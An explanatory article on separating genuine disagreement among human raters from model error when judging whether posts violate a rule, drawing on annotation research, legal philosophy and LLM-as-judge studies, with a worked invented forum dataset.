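# Separating genuine human disagreement from model error when judging whether a norm was followed

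## Why a mismatch with a human label is not yet a model error

Norm application is the task of deciding whether a case complies with or violates a given rule, policy or moral norm. Forum moderators do this when they review reported posts, and a large language model can do it when given the rule and the post. The answer on one case, such as "violation" or "no violation", is a *verdict*, and a person who gives verdicts is a *rater*. Developers commonly test a model by comparing its verdicts with those of raters and counting each mismatch as a model error. This assumes that the rater judged correctly and that the rule settles the case. When either assumption is false, some mismatches don't reflect the model's quality, and the problem is to find out how many.

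### One post and two verdicts

Suppose a forum has the rule "Do not insult other users." In a thread about rent control, one user answers another: "Have you ever opened an economics book? Rent caps shrink the supply of flats, and every city that tried them found that out." A rater marks the post as a violation, but the model returns "no violation".

The model may be wrong. A verdict is a *model error* when neither a defensible reading of the rule nor a reasonable difference of judgment supports it. If the post had ended with "you illiterate clown", a verdict of "no violation" would clearly be a model error. It is harder to show that the same verdict is an error for the post as written.

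The rater may also have made a mistake. Perhaps the writer was quoting the line about the economics book from an earlier comment in order to complain about it, and the rater missed the quotation marks at the end of a long session. Here, *human error* means a verdict the rater would withdraw on careful reconsideration. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition. It calls a label an error when someone assigned it for an invalid reason, and it identifies errors by asking annotators whether their own earlier labels still make sense to them. Checks sometimes favor the model's rating over the human's. In one experiment in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers and language models had rated the same summaries differently, and the experts' ratings were more often closer to the models'.

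It is also possible that nobody has made a mistake. The annotation notes in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study that had Reddit comments labelled for personal attacks, support either verdict. Their criteria for an attack include condescension and accusations of ignorance, and the question about the economics book is arguably both. But in borderline cases, such as rude comments, the annotators labelled a comment an attack if it did not engage with the one it answered. This one does engage, since it gives a reason. A rule as short as "Do not insult other users" contains neither test, so a careful reader could reach either verdict.

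A single mismatch can mean that the model is wrong, that the human label is wrong, or that the text and rule allow several readings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) argues that the usual way of validating models in political science, comparing their output with one set of human labels, can establish whether a model reproduces those labels but cannot distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters in practice because retraining the model does not clarify a vague rule, and rewriting the rule does not help a tired rater.

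*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), by two researchers at Reddit, estimates how many mismatches are model errors. It examines 6,760 cases in which a moderation model disagreed with the human label, from a sample that deliberately included many contested cases. A second language model checked whether the written rules could support the first model's verdict. It found no such support in 19.4% of the cases. In the rest, it found that the rules could support the verdict even though the moderator had decided otherwise. The 19.4% is one model's opinion of another. The second model's audit had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judgments of 121 people on 30 cases, which is respectable but leaves considerable room for error. Even if the true share of model errors were twice as large, counting every mismatch as an error would still greatly overstate the number of errors.

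### Variation and error

When raters disagree and each has a valid reason, the disagreement is called *human label variation*. Seeing it requires keeping every rater's verdict on a case and recording the *label distribution*, the share of raters who gave each possible verdict.

One such distribution comes from outside moderation. A hundred people read the sentence "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside" and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two answered that it follows, 17 that the first sentence leaves the matter open, and one that the two sentences contradict each other. The 82 and the 17 disagree about how electronics relates to "technological advances" in general, and both readings are defensible. The single vote for contradiction looks like a mistake, but the count alone doesn't prove it, because that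 rater may have noticed something the others missed.

Repeating a question helps, to some extent, to separate genuine disagreement from annotator error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement and distinguishes what a person believes the right label to be from how reliably they express it. In one example, an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on the next. Tiredness or distraction might explain the change, but a difference of outlook does not. Repetition may not reveal other errors, because an annotator without medical knowledge may get the same health claim wrong every time.

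Persistent differences are difficult to classify. A rater might, for example, always treat sarcasm as an insult. If every post has one true label, this habit is a bias, and it produces errors whenever the true label is "no violation". If the true label can differ from person to person, as Chew and colleagues allow in a second version of their model, the same habit may just reflect what the rater considers an insult. Both descriptions fit the same verdicts and differ only in what they assume about the task.

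Which assumption is better depends on what people have to judge. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document is at one end, where a differing answer is almost certainly a mistake. Identifying sexist or political language is at the other end, because annotators have to draw on their own background and beliefs. Deciding whether a remark insults someone is nearer the second end. Kraus and Kroll warn that people also misread and misclick on subjective tasks, so not all disagreement on them can be treated as meaningful.

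### From the gold label to human label variation

For a long time, most dataset builders stored a single "gold" label for each example rather than the distribution of labels people gave. They settled any differences between annotators, often by majority vote, and treated the result as the right answer when scoring systems. Often they collected too few labels to find any differences. Aroyo and Welty (2015) report in *Truth Is a Lie* that a single annotator commonly saw more than 90% of the examples in a dataset, with the small remainder used to check agreement.

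Aroyo and Welty attacked this practice in their article, using evidence from medical text. One sentence described patients with kidney failure who receive a contrast agent and show signs of a disease. Some annotators thought the sentence expressed a cause, while others thought it expressed a side effect. The two researchers found either reading reasonable, and most experts could not make the distinction either. Aroyo and Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation, beginning with the beliefs that each example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is a sign of bad data. They proposed giving each sentence to many workers and adding up the answers instead of using a gold label. For one sentence, 13 workers chose the same relation and nobody chose another, while the choices for the next sentence were spread over five options.

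A scatter like that can come from a vague sentence, overlapping categories or an inattentive worker, and Aroyo and Welty built separate scores for sentences, categories and workers. Their article called the idea of a single truth a fallacy, but it still allowed for human error by counting workers as low quality if they kept disagreeing with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker.

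A year later, in *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) studied a task very close to the forum example. They had crowd workers label more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, trained a classifier, and found that it could match the pooled judgment of three workers. Scoring a classifier by the number of workers it can match assumes that one worker's label is an imperfect standard.

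In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) brought scattered work on the subject together under the term "human label variation". She chose "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views in question cannot all hold. She treated errors, such as slips of attention, as separate from this variation. Plank accepted majority vote for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but objected to using it for questions like whether a comment is toxic. She also noted that researchers had largely overlooked the problem of distinguishing errors from meaningful variation.

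In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) describe how the field first discarded variation in human labels as noise and later used it as a signal for improving models. They argue that preserving this variation should now be an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*), because it carries the plurality of human values. They criticise preference datasets, the collections of human choices between model answers that developers use to train chatbots, because the major public ones have a single annotator per example or one consensus label. Yet in two preference datasets they discuss, more than 30% of the examples contain disagreement, and pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, likewise describe a "ground truth" paradigm that treats disagreement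 as technical noise.

Even someone who doesn't value variation in itself needs a record of it to judge whether a model's mismatches are unusual, because that depends on how often people mismatch. But Xu and colleagues concede that reliably separating variation from annotation error remains an open problem, even when annotators explain their choices.

### Comparing the model with the spread among people

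The basic comparison is whether the model differs from people more than people differ from one another. Several raters and the model judge the same cases under the same instructions. The amount of disagreement between one rater and another is the *human baseline*. If the model disagrees with raters by more than that, the surplus is *excess divergence*, which needs an explanation in terms of the model. In the rent-control thread, we can learn little from the mismatch with one rater until we know whether other raters would have disagreed with that rater too. They might well have, since *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reddit's own moderators dispute roughly one case in seven.

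*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether a language model can be trusted to judge if chatbot responses commit particular violations. Six people independently labelled 30 responses each, so that each of the 90 responses had two human labels, and the model labelled all 90. The model matched the human label in 86.7% of comparisons. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the remaining 13% or so could be a serious problem or a normal level of disagreement. The right comparison is with how well people agree with each other. On Cohen's kappa, an agreement score that corrects for chance, the model's agreement with people was within 0.05 of people's agreement with each other. With only three pairs of people and 30 responses per pair, a gap of that size could be due to chance in either direction.

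A result like this is evidence about the model, but it does not prove the model right, because nobody has observed the correct verdicts. Nakamura and colleagues call such evidence indirect for this reason. People and the model may share a mistake. In O'Herlihy and Català's data, about 6% of the model's decisions matched the human label although the auditing model found no support for them in the rules, and a comparison based on agreement counts all of these as successes. Average disagreement rates can also mislead, because a model might disagree with people exactly as often as they disagree with one another but do so on the wrong posts, letting through gross insults that no two people would disagree about.

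A model can disagree with human raters more than they disagree with one another and still be right. If the raters all rush in the same way, they will agree with one another and differ from a model that read the posts properly. Someone therefore has to review the posts where the model and raters disagree before concluding that the model was wrong.

### An invented data set

Every measure is illustrated with the same small invented data set, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. The data set has 100 forum posts, one rule ("Do not insult other users"), and 10 raters, who each label every post "violation" or "no violation". The posts fall into three groups.

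| Posts | Raters answering "violation" | Raters answering "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | 3 |

The first 80 posts are *clear cases*, on which all the raters agree (in real data, agreement among nearly all of them would be enough). The last 20 are *contested cases*, on which raters split. Real posts divide people in different proportions, some nine to one and others evenly, but using a single kind of split makes it easier to see where each number comes from.

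The counts do not record who dissented. The same three people may dissent on every contested post, as they would if they shared a narrower idea of what an insult is, or the dissenters may change from post to post. The counts also do not record whether any dissenting verdict is a slip.

Seven raters read the reply about the economics book, one of the contested posts, as an insult, and three read it as a sharp way of arguing. A majority vote would store only "violation" as the gold label, so the model's "no violation" would count as an error even though three of the ten raters gave the same verdict.

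## Deciding whether human agreement is the right standard

Before collecting labels, an evaluator has to decide whether the raters' judgments are the standard or only evidence of a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice into a decision tree with two questions. The first is whether the task has *objectivity*, meaning that every case has a correct answer regardless of what raters say. Whether a tumor is present has such an answer, while whether a joke is funny depends on the listener. The second is whether the task has *equanimity*, meaning that a mistake does the same harm however obvious the case was. For a patient, a missed tumor is equally dangerous whether most radiologists would have spotted it or only a few. For the hospital, missing a tumor that 90% of radiologists would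 have caught can cost more in court than missing one that 60% would have.

| Does every case have a correct answer? | Does every mistake do equal harm? | What to score the model against |
|---|---|---|
| No | (does not matter) | Each rater separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | Each rater separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | Yes, and someone can supply the correct answers | The correct answers |
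| Yes | Yes, but nobody can supply them | No method has a theoretical justification |

The second row is a compromise. Resnick and colleagues prefer it to other ways of penalizing obvious mistakes more heavily because an evaluator can compute it directly from the labels. It suits moderators who believe their forum's policy settles every post but who still worry more about gross insults than borderline ones. Resnick and colleagues consider the situation in the last row uncommon, since a biopsy or a fraud investigation, for example, usually reveals the objective truth eventually. That is less reassuring for norm application, where no comparable test can establish whether a post was an insult.

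### Scoring against one rater at a time

To follow the advice in the first two rows, the evaluator computes the model's agreement with each rater and averages the results. On a contested post from the invented data set, a model that answers "violation" scores 0.7 and one that answers "no violation" scores 0.3.

Suppose raters agree unanimously on 80 of 100 posts, and 70% of them see a violation in each of the other 20. One model gets all 80 clear cases right but answers "no violation" on the 20 contested posts. Another sides with the majority on the contested posts but misses all 20 posts that every rater called a violation. Scored against the majority vote, both get 80%. Scored against each rater and averaged, the first gets 86% (80 + 20 × 0.3) and the second gets 74% (60 + 20 × 0.7). Majority-vote scoring therefore treats siding with the minority on 20 contested posts the same as missing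 20 unanimous violations. The highest possible average score against individual raters is 94%, because 30% of them disagree with the majority on each contested post.

Resnick and colleagues prove that the score against a single randomly chosen rater is an unbiased estimate of how well the model matches people's judgments. Averaging this score over more raters makes the estimate steadier, but scoring against a majority vote can distort it, as their counterexample shows. On every item, 60% of people say "violation" and the model always does too, so it agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It would agree with the majority of three raters 64.8% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though people's judgments stay the same.

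The proof assumes that each label reflects what the rater thinks, so misclicks and misreadings must be removed first. The raters must also come from the population whose judgment is the standard, since an average over a different population would estimate the wrong group's judgment. If both conditions hold, the same framework can express a model's performance as a "rater equivalence", the size of the smallest panel of people that would do as well.

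### Whether a written policy settles every case

According to Resnick and colleagues, a reasonable analyst could answer the objectivity question either way for content moderation. They imagine two posts, one that 90% of raters call a violation and one that 60% do. If the policy settles every case, both posts may be violations and the second is just harder to recognize. If the policy only guides judgment, the first post is more of a violation than the second.

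People who write policies for large platforms often want the policy to settle every case. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that labels content under whatever policy a platform gives it. The paper explains that platforms write frontline policies as black-and-white codes because hundreds of reviewers have to reach the same decisions. Most reviewers are not allowed to use their own discretion, and the policy often tells them when to escalate a difficult case. In this view, a seven-to-three split means that the policy is flawed or was misread, and the solution is a longer policy with definitions, exceptions and borderline examples.

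Chakrabarti and colleagues call a policy deterministic if people who apply it independently reach an agreement score (F1) of at least 0.9 out of 1, and they admit that very subjective categories may never reach that score. Their drafting method, however, relied heavily on a language-model tool, which labeled the same posts under two wordings of a policy. They revised the text where the labels differed and repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed at the 0.9 level. This is good evidence that the tool applies the wording consistently, but weaker evidence that people applying the policy independently would agree.

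Legal philosophers have argued about the same question for decades. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. The public is divided over whether a contract is sacrilegious merely because the parties signed it on a Sunday. Few of the legislators had thought about this, and they are now evenly split too. Dworkin argues that the question may still have a right answer, just as there is a right answer to whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, even though we don't know it.

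Part of Dworkin's argument is about the purpose of legal concepts. A judge has a duty to enforce a contract if it is valid and a duty not to if it isn't, so lawyers treat "valid" and "not valid" as the only possibilities. "Violation" works similarly on a forum, where a moderator has to remove the post or leave it up. But the need to decide doesn't show that the rule determines the decision. Dworkin also claims that questions without a right answer are very rare, but that claim is about mature legal systems, which, unlike a forum with a five-word rule, have a great deal of earlier law to draw on.

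H.L.A. Hart, the legal philosopher Dworkin was answering, thought that rules leave some cases undecided. Suppose a law bans vehicles from a park, and it is established that cars count. Pomona College's course notes *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* give the example of a rickshaw, when neither the statute nor any earlier decision covers anything like it. On Hart's account, a judge who decides that case makes new law rather than finding the answer in existing law. Hart called such cases the "penumbra" of a rule and the clear ones its "core". But he didn't think the penumbra made rules empty. As Schauer (2008) explains, Hart's complaint against the legal realists was that they treated the often-litigated cases at the edge as typical of law in general. Similarly, someone who thinks the insult rule leaves 20 posts open can still hold that it settles the other 80.

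Rule-writers may also leave a rule open deliberately. O'Herlihy and Català defend Reddit's broad principles, arguing that they cover situations nobody foresaw, while very specific rules can create loopholes. They also tested how much of the openness comes from showing readers too little of the rule. They gave an auditing model 37,286 moderation decisions from one large community, r/AskReddit, with three versions of the same rules. With only the rule headings, the model classified the opposite decision as also supportable in 18.2% of cases. Adding short descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions and examples reduced it to 7.4%. The exact figures depend on how one language model interprets rules, but the drop suggests that raters should see the whole policy before anyone concludes that it leaves a case open.

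Whether human agreement is the right standard can vary from case to case. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark that combines images and text, models must label a case "decidable" or "underdetermined", depending on whether the rules lead to a single outcome. This can reveal when a model treats an open case as settled. A forum could make a similar distinction for each rule, treating a ban on posting phone numbers as objective and a ban on insults as partly open.

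### Rules with an authoritative interpreter

Some rules have a person or body whose job is to interpret them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case from 1951. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tires on a road, and Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that the law existed partly to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels could damage whatever they carried.

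Suppose ten members of the public had voted on the chicken coop and seven had sided with the magistrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it absurd to give such opinions legal force on the question the court had the duty to decide. After the appeal, a model that labels the coop "not a vehicle" is wrong about the law, even if it agrees with most of the raters. Similarly, if a forum's policy team has ruled that mocking someone's knowledge counts as an insult, three dissenting raters don't make "no violation" an acceptable verdict on the economics post. Their dissent shows only that ordinary readers find the rule hard to apply.

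A split among lay raters also doesn't justify either verdict before the policy team has ruled. It means that people are unsure what the team would say, which is a reason to ask. If Dworkin is right, the team's ruling may show that verdicts the model gave earlier were wrong all along, whereas if Hart is right, the ruling just makes the rule more specific, and those verdicts weren't errors when the model gave them. A fair test avoids this problem by scoring the model only against rulings it had access to.

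Interpreters can make mistakes too. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that courts have some discretion but denied that this turns law into a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. Likewise, a policy team can misapply its own policy. One easy check is to have two members of the team rule separately on the same posts. If they can't agree, the team isn't a reliable authority on the policy.

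Many of the principles that developers write for language models have no authoritative interpreter. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares training models on written principles with the American legal system. Courts follow precedent and review one another's decisions, and agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. The training methods examined in the paper have nothing comparable. A model told to "minimize harm" may count only physical injury in one case and damage to someone's reputation in the next, and no higher authority decides which reading is correct. He, Nadeem and colleagues accept that a vague rule can be a legitimate choice because it adapts better to unforeseen circumstances, but they argue that its value depends on having institutions to prevent misreading. Without those institutions, an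 evaluator can rely on raters, but then has to acknowledge that the test measures agreement with those raters.

### Human labels that are 90% correct

Sometimes the evaluator believes that every case has a right answer but has only human labels to work with. Knowing roughly how accurate the labels are isn't enough, as Resnick and colleagues show with an example in which half the items are truly positive and human labels are correct on 90% of both the positive and the negative items. Here are two models that could result, counted over 100 posts.

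| | Perfect model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct, model correct | 90 | 80 |
| Label correct, model wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Label wrong, model correct | 10 | 0 |
| Label wrong, model wrong | 0 | 10 |
| **Agreement with the labels** | **90** | **90** |
| **Correct verdicts** | **100** | **80** |

Suppose human raters judge 100 cases and get ten wrong. A model that judges every case correctly agrees with the raters on 90 cases, so it scores 90%. A model that makes 20 mistakes also scores 90% if ten of them match the raters' mistakes. A model that copies every human label scores 100%, higher than the perfect model, even though only 90 of its verdicts are correct.

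With two possible verdicts, the model makes *e* + *d* − 2*u* mistakes, where *e* is the number of wrong labels, *d* is the number of posts on which the model and the label differ, and *u* is the number of those posts on which the label is wrong. In the example, *e* and *d* are both 10, so the model makes no mistakes if *u* is 10 and 20 mistakes if *u* is 0. We can get *e* from the error rate of the labels and *d* by comparing the model with the labels, but neither is enough to work out *u*.

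One way around this is to assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. A model with accuracy *p* would then agree with the labels at a rate of 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.9 gives *p* = 1, so both models would count as perfect after this correction. Resnick and colleagues warn that the assumption is generally unsafe, because classifiers may rely on different features from people or process them differently. There is also reason to expect language models to share the raters' mistakes, since they learn from human writing and often from human ratings.

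Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. In one of Resnick and colleagues' simulations, raters mislabel 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones, independently of one another. A model that is right 99% of the time agrees with a single rater on 74% of items. It agrees with the majority of five raters on 88%, because the vote cancels some of their mistakes. If all five raters share a misunderstanding, a majority vote won't correct it.

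Suppose five of the 60 posts that all ten raters accepted contain an insult in slang that none of them knows. If the model doesn't know the slang either, it accepts all five posts too. The human baseline shows no disagreement on these posts, the model shows no excess divergence, and the five insults stay up. Comparing the model with these raters can't reveal a bias that it shares with all of them.

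Finding the mistakes that the model and the raters share takes outside information, such as a ruling from the policy team or the opinion of someone who knows the slang. Reviewing only the posts where the model and the raters differ can reveal *u*, but the shared mistakes are among the posts where they agree. The evaluator also needs to check a random sample of those posts, even though it will look like a waste of the policy team's time.

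### When the human standard breaks its own rule

A human reference can also fall short of its designers' own standard, and an evaluator can check for this without knowing the right answers. MoReBench tests moral reasoning with dilemmas and lists of criteria that professional philosophers wrote. An automated judge decides whether a model's analysis meets each criterion. The philosophers were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, rather than points tied to one line of argument.

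Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this generality requirement. GPT-5.4 flagged those that failed it and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The judge then scored the models' original answers again. The average over 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16.8 points. Almost all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria.

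The models' answers hadn't changed, so the original scores didn't measure moral reasoning alone. Much of the shortfall depended on how the philosophers had worded their criteria. But broader criteria are easier to meet, so higher scores after the rewrite don't by themselves show that the models reason well. Some of the original demands may have been reasonable. Two language models decided which demands were too specific, and both were among the 13 whose scores went up.

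The small models gained about as much as the large ones. The very small Gemma 3 4B reached 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. Small models may be nearly as good at this kind of analysis, or the new criteria may be too easy to show a difference between them. Zhu and Lazar concede that scoring by criteria can't properly test whether an answer's recommendation follows from its argument. They also point out that the judge had no human-written analyses of the same dilemmas to score. Without that comparison, even the original 70.9 could be below, at or above the human level.

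## Choosing the question, the answer options and the raters

When an evaluator measures a model against people's judgments, the question, the answer options and the instructions given to raters all affect the labels. The model's answers may differ from the raters' only because they answered slightly different questions. A real difference may also stay hidden, because a form with only two options records a confident judgment and a guess in the same way.

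### Asking about the facts or about the rule

An evaluator can turn many rules into a checklist of facts. For "Do not insult other users", the list might contain name-calling, slurs and mockery of someone's knowledge. Raters mark which of these a post contains, and a program returns "violation" if they mark any. This seems more objective than asking raters whether the post breaks the rule, and logically the two methods should give the same result. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do.

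They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in the dress code or high sugar content in the meal policy. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, labelled them under one of two conditions. In each condition, 20 workers labelled each image or text.

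In the factual condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't see the code and weren't told that their answers would decide whether someone had broken a rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a worker marked at least one feature. In the rule condition, workers read the code, said whether the object violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

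Workers in the rule condition found fewer violations under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each object separately, labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of objects even when the conditions don't differ, so the 3.5% could be due to chance, although the average shift for comments was too consistent to be explained that way. The effect was larger on contentious objects, meaning those with at least 20% disagreement among the factual labels. Labels differed significantly for 63% of contentious meals.

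Part of the gap might come from the checklist, since its three questions give a worker three chances to say yes by mistake. If workers wrongly marked each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless objects would be counted as violations. But workers in the rule condition also marked 11 of the 12 features less often, which the extra chances for error can't explain. They had usually just given a verdict, and someone who has answered "no violation" has a reason to leave the boxes empty. On a sample of objects, however, the verdicts did not differ significantly when workers gave them after marking the features instead of before.

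Another possible explanation is that workers who read the code knew more about the setting. The same outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but little for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore ran a third condition, in which workers answered the factual questions and saw a description of the setting but no code. The answers still differed significantly from those in the rule condition under all four codes. For meals and pets, the description made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of objects with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

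The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict may harm someone, whereas a wrong answer about sugar content only gets the description of a lunch wrong. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to give a verdict and then justify it.

The choice of question also affected models trained on the answers. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on verdicts from the rule condition. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported violations too often. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some of those comparisons were not statistically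 significant.

A language model that reads the rule in its prompt doesn't need such training labels, but the labels used to test it can cause the same problem. In the invented data set, the raters answered the rule question and found an average of 14 violations each among the 20 contested posts. Suppose ten other people are asked "Does this post belittle another user?" and nine of them say yes to each post, for an average of 18 per person. A model that answers the rule question and reports 14 violations matches the average of the first group, but it appears to miss four if the evaluator uses the second group's labels.

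### Asking for a personal view or a prescribed reading

Even raters who have the rule in front of them may not know whether to apply their own idea of an insult or the forum's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call instructions *descriptive* if they invite raters' own views and *prescriptive* if they tell raters to apply one reading, set out in guidelines. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for their factual condition.)

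Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement among several raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
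| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The prescriptive question made no difference without the detailed guidelines. People with only a short definition agreed as little as people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. Much the same applies to a forum that shows raters "Do not insult other users" and asks whether a post breaks the rule. Its staff may think they are measuring how people apply the policy when they are collecting raters' own opinions. According to *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), this problem is common in hate speech datasets, most of which need consistent labels but many of which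 use definitions loose enough to let in unintended subjectivity.

The instructions also determine the human baseline. Pairs of raters in the own-view group disagreed on about 26% of the posts, compared with 6% in the group with detailed guidelines. A model that disagrees with raters on 15% of posts could therefore look good against the first baseline and bad against the second. Neither baseline is correct in general. The forum should ask users for their own views if it wants to know how they see insults, and use raters who have read its policy if it wants that policy applied.

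When raters disagree under prescriptive instructions, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate and need rewriting. Under descriptive instructions, the disagreement may be what the evaluator wanted to record or it may be a slip, and the evaluator can't tell which from an agreement score. Prescriptive instructions still leave some room for personal judgment because no guidelines cover every post. *Hate Speech Criteria* points out that experts may differ even in criminal law, the most prescriptive setting.

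High agreement can also come from how an organization manages its raters. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* describes a common practice in assessments where two people grade each piece of work. If their grades differ by more than one category, a third person's grade replaces whichever of the two is further from it. Graders who are often discrepant have to retrain and may lose the job, so they have a reason to guess what their colleagues will say. With only two possible verdicts, a forum's raters can't differ by more than one category, so the forum would need a stricter rule. Any disagreement would bring in a third rater, whose verdict would replace the one it contradicts. The forum's records would then show perfect agreement on all 20 contested posts. The human baseline for disagreement would fall to zero, and a model that split on these posts just as people originally did would seem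 to diverge from them. An evaluator who inherits labels from a moderation team should therefore ask for the verdicts from before anyone resolved the conflicts.

### Forcing one answer

Raters in the invented data set who found both verdicts reasonable had no way to say so. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine how this affects comparisons between people and "judge" models, which are language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems. They call an item indeterminate when its instructions allow more than one correct rating, because either context is missing or the definition is incomplete. A *forced-choice* question makes the rater pick one option, while a *response-set* question asks for every option that could reasonably apply.

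Consider the reply about the economics book, and suppose two groups of ten people hold the same range of views about it.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Only "violation" is reasonable | 5 | 5 |
| Only "no violation" is reasonable | 1 | 1 |
| Both are reasonable | 4 | 4 |
| **Choose "violation" when forced** | **7** | **5** |
| **Choose "no violation" when forced** | **3** | **5** |

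The four people in the first group who accept both verdicts split evenly, so two of them answer "violation" along with the five who see only a violation. In the second group, all four give the writer the benefit of the doubt and answer "no violation". The two groups read the post and the rule the same way and differ only in how they break ties, but the forced answers make the second group look more tolerant of sharp remarks. A response-set question would show no difference, because in both groups nine people would accept "violation" and five would accept "no violation".

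The share who answer "violation" when forced to choose one verdict is *v* + *bf*, where *v* is the share who find only that verdict reasonable, *b* is the share who find both reasonable, and *f* is the fraction of these who then pick "violation". This is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5 for the second. The gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found between factual and rule questions could partly be a change in *f*, if unsure people lean toward "yes" when describing an object and "no" when accusing someone.

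We can't infer raters' views from their forced answers alone. A seven-to-three split could come from ten people who each see only one reasonable verdict, or from ten who all find both verdicts reasonable, seven of whom happen to tick "violation". Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can recover the views only if the task tells raters what to do when several options seem correct. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of views fit the same shares of answers, even when nobody makes a mistake.

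Their full model also accounts for mistakes, so it divides the variation in ratings into three parts. The first is real differences of interpretation, which are differences between the response sets that people would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. The second is error. For example, a rater who misses the quotation marks around the economics remark may report that only "violation" is reasonable, but would change that response after a second look. The third comes from the forced choice, which reduces each reported set to a single answer. All three contribute to the 7–3 split that the evaluator sees, but the evaluator wants to compare the model being evaluated with people on the first.

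Forcing a single answer can hide a difference between a judge model and people, or create one. In an example from the paper, 40% of people find only the first of two options reasonable, 50% find only the second reasonable, and 10% accept both but choose the second when forced. Their forced answers split 40–60. One judge model never treats the first option as the only reasonable one, but it accepts both 40% of the time and then picks the first. Its answers also split 40–60, so it appears to match people perfectly. Another judge has the same response sets as people but picks the first option when both apply. Its answers split 50–50, so it ranks lower in the usual comparison.

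Such differences in tie-breaking occur in real models. Guerdan and colleagues asked judge models both kinds of question and estimated how often a model that gave the unfavorable answer when forced would also have accepted the favorable one. For summary fluency, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. Two models can therefore differ in their forced answers mainly because one is more reluctant to call a doubtful summary fluent.

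Guerdan and colleagues had nine commercial models act as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. They chose the best judge by its agreement with people's forced answers, then tested it on practical uses such as deciding which outputs to filter. Judges chosen this way performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets. In an earlier set of results with eight models, Mistral Small ranked second to last on toxicity when judged by agreement with forced answers and first when judged by response sets.

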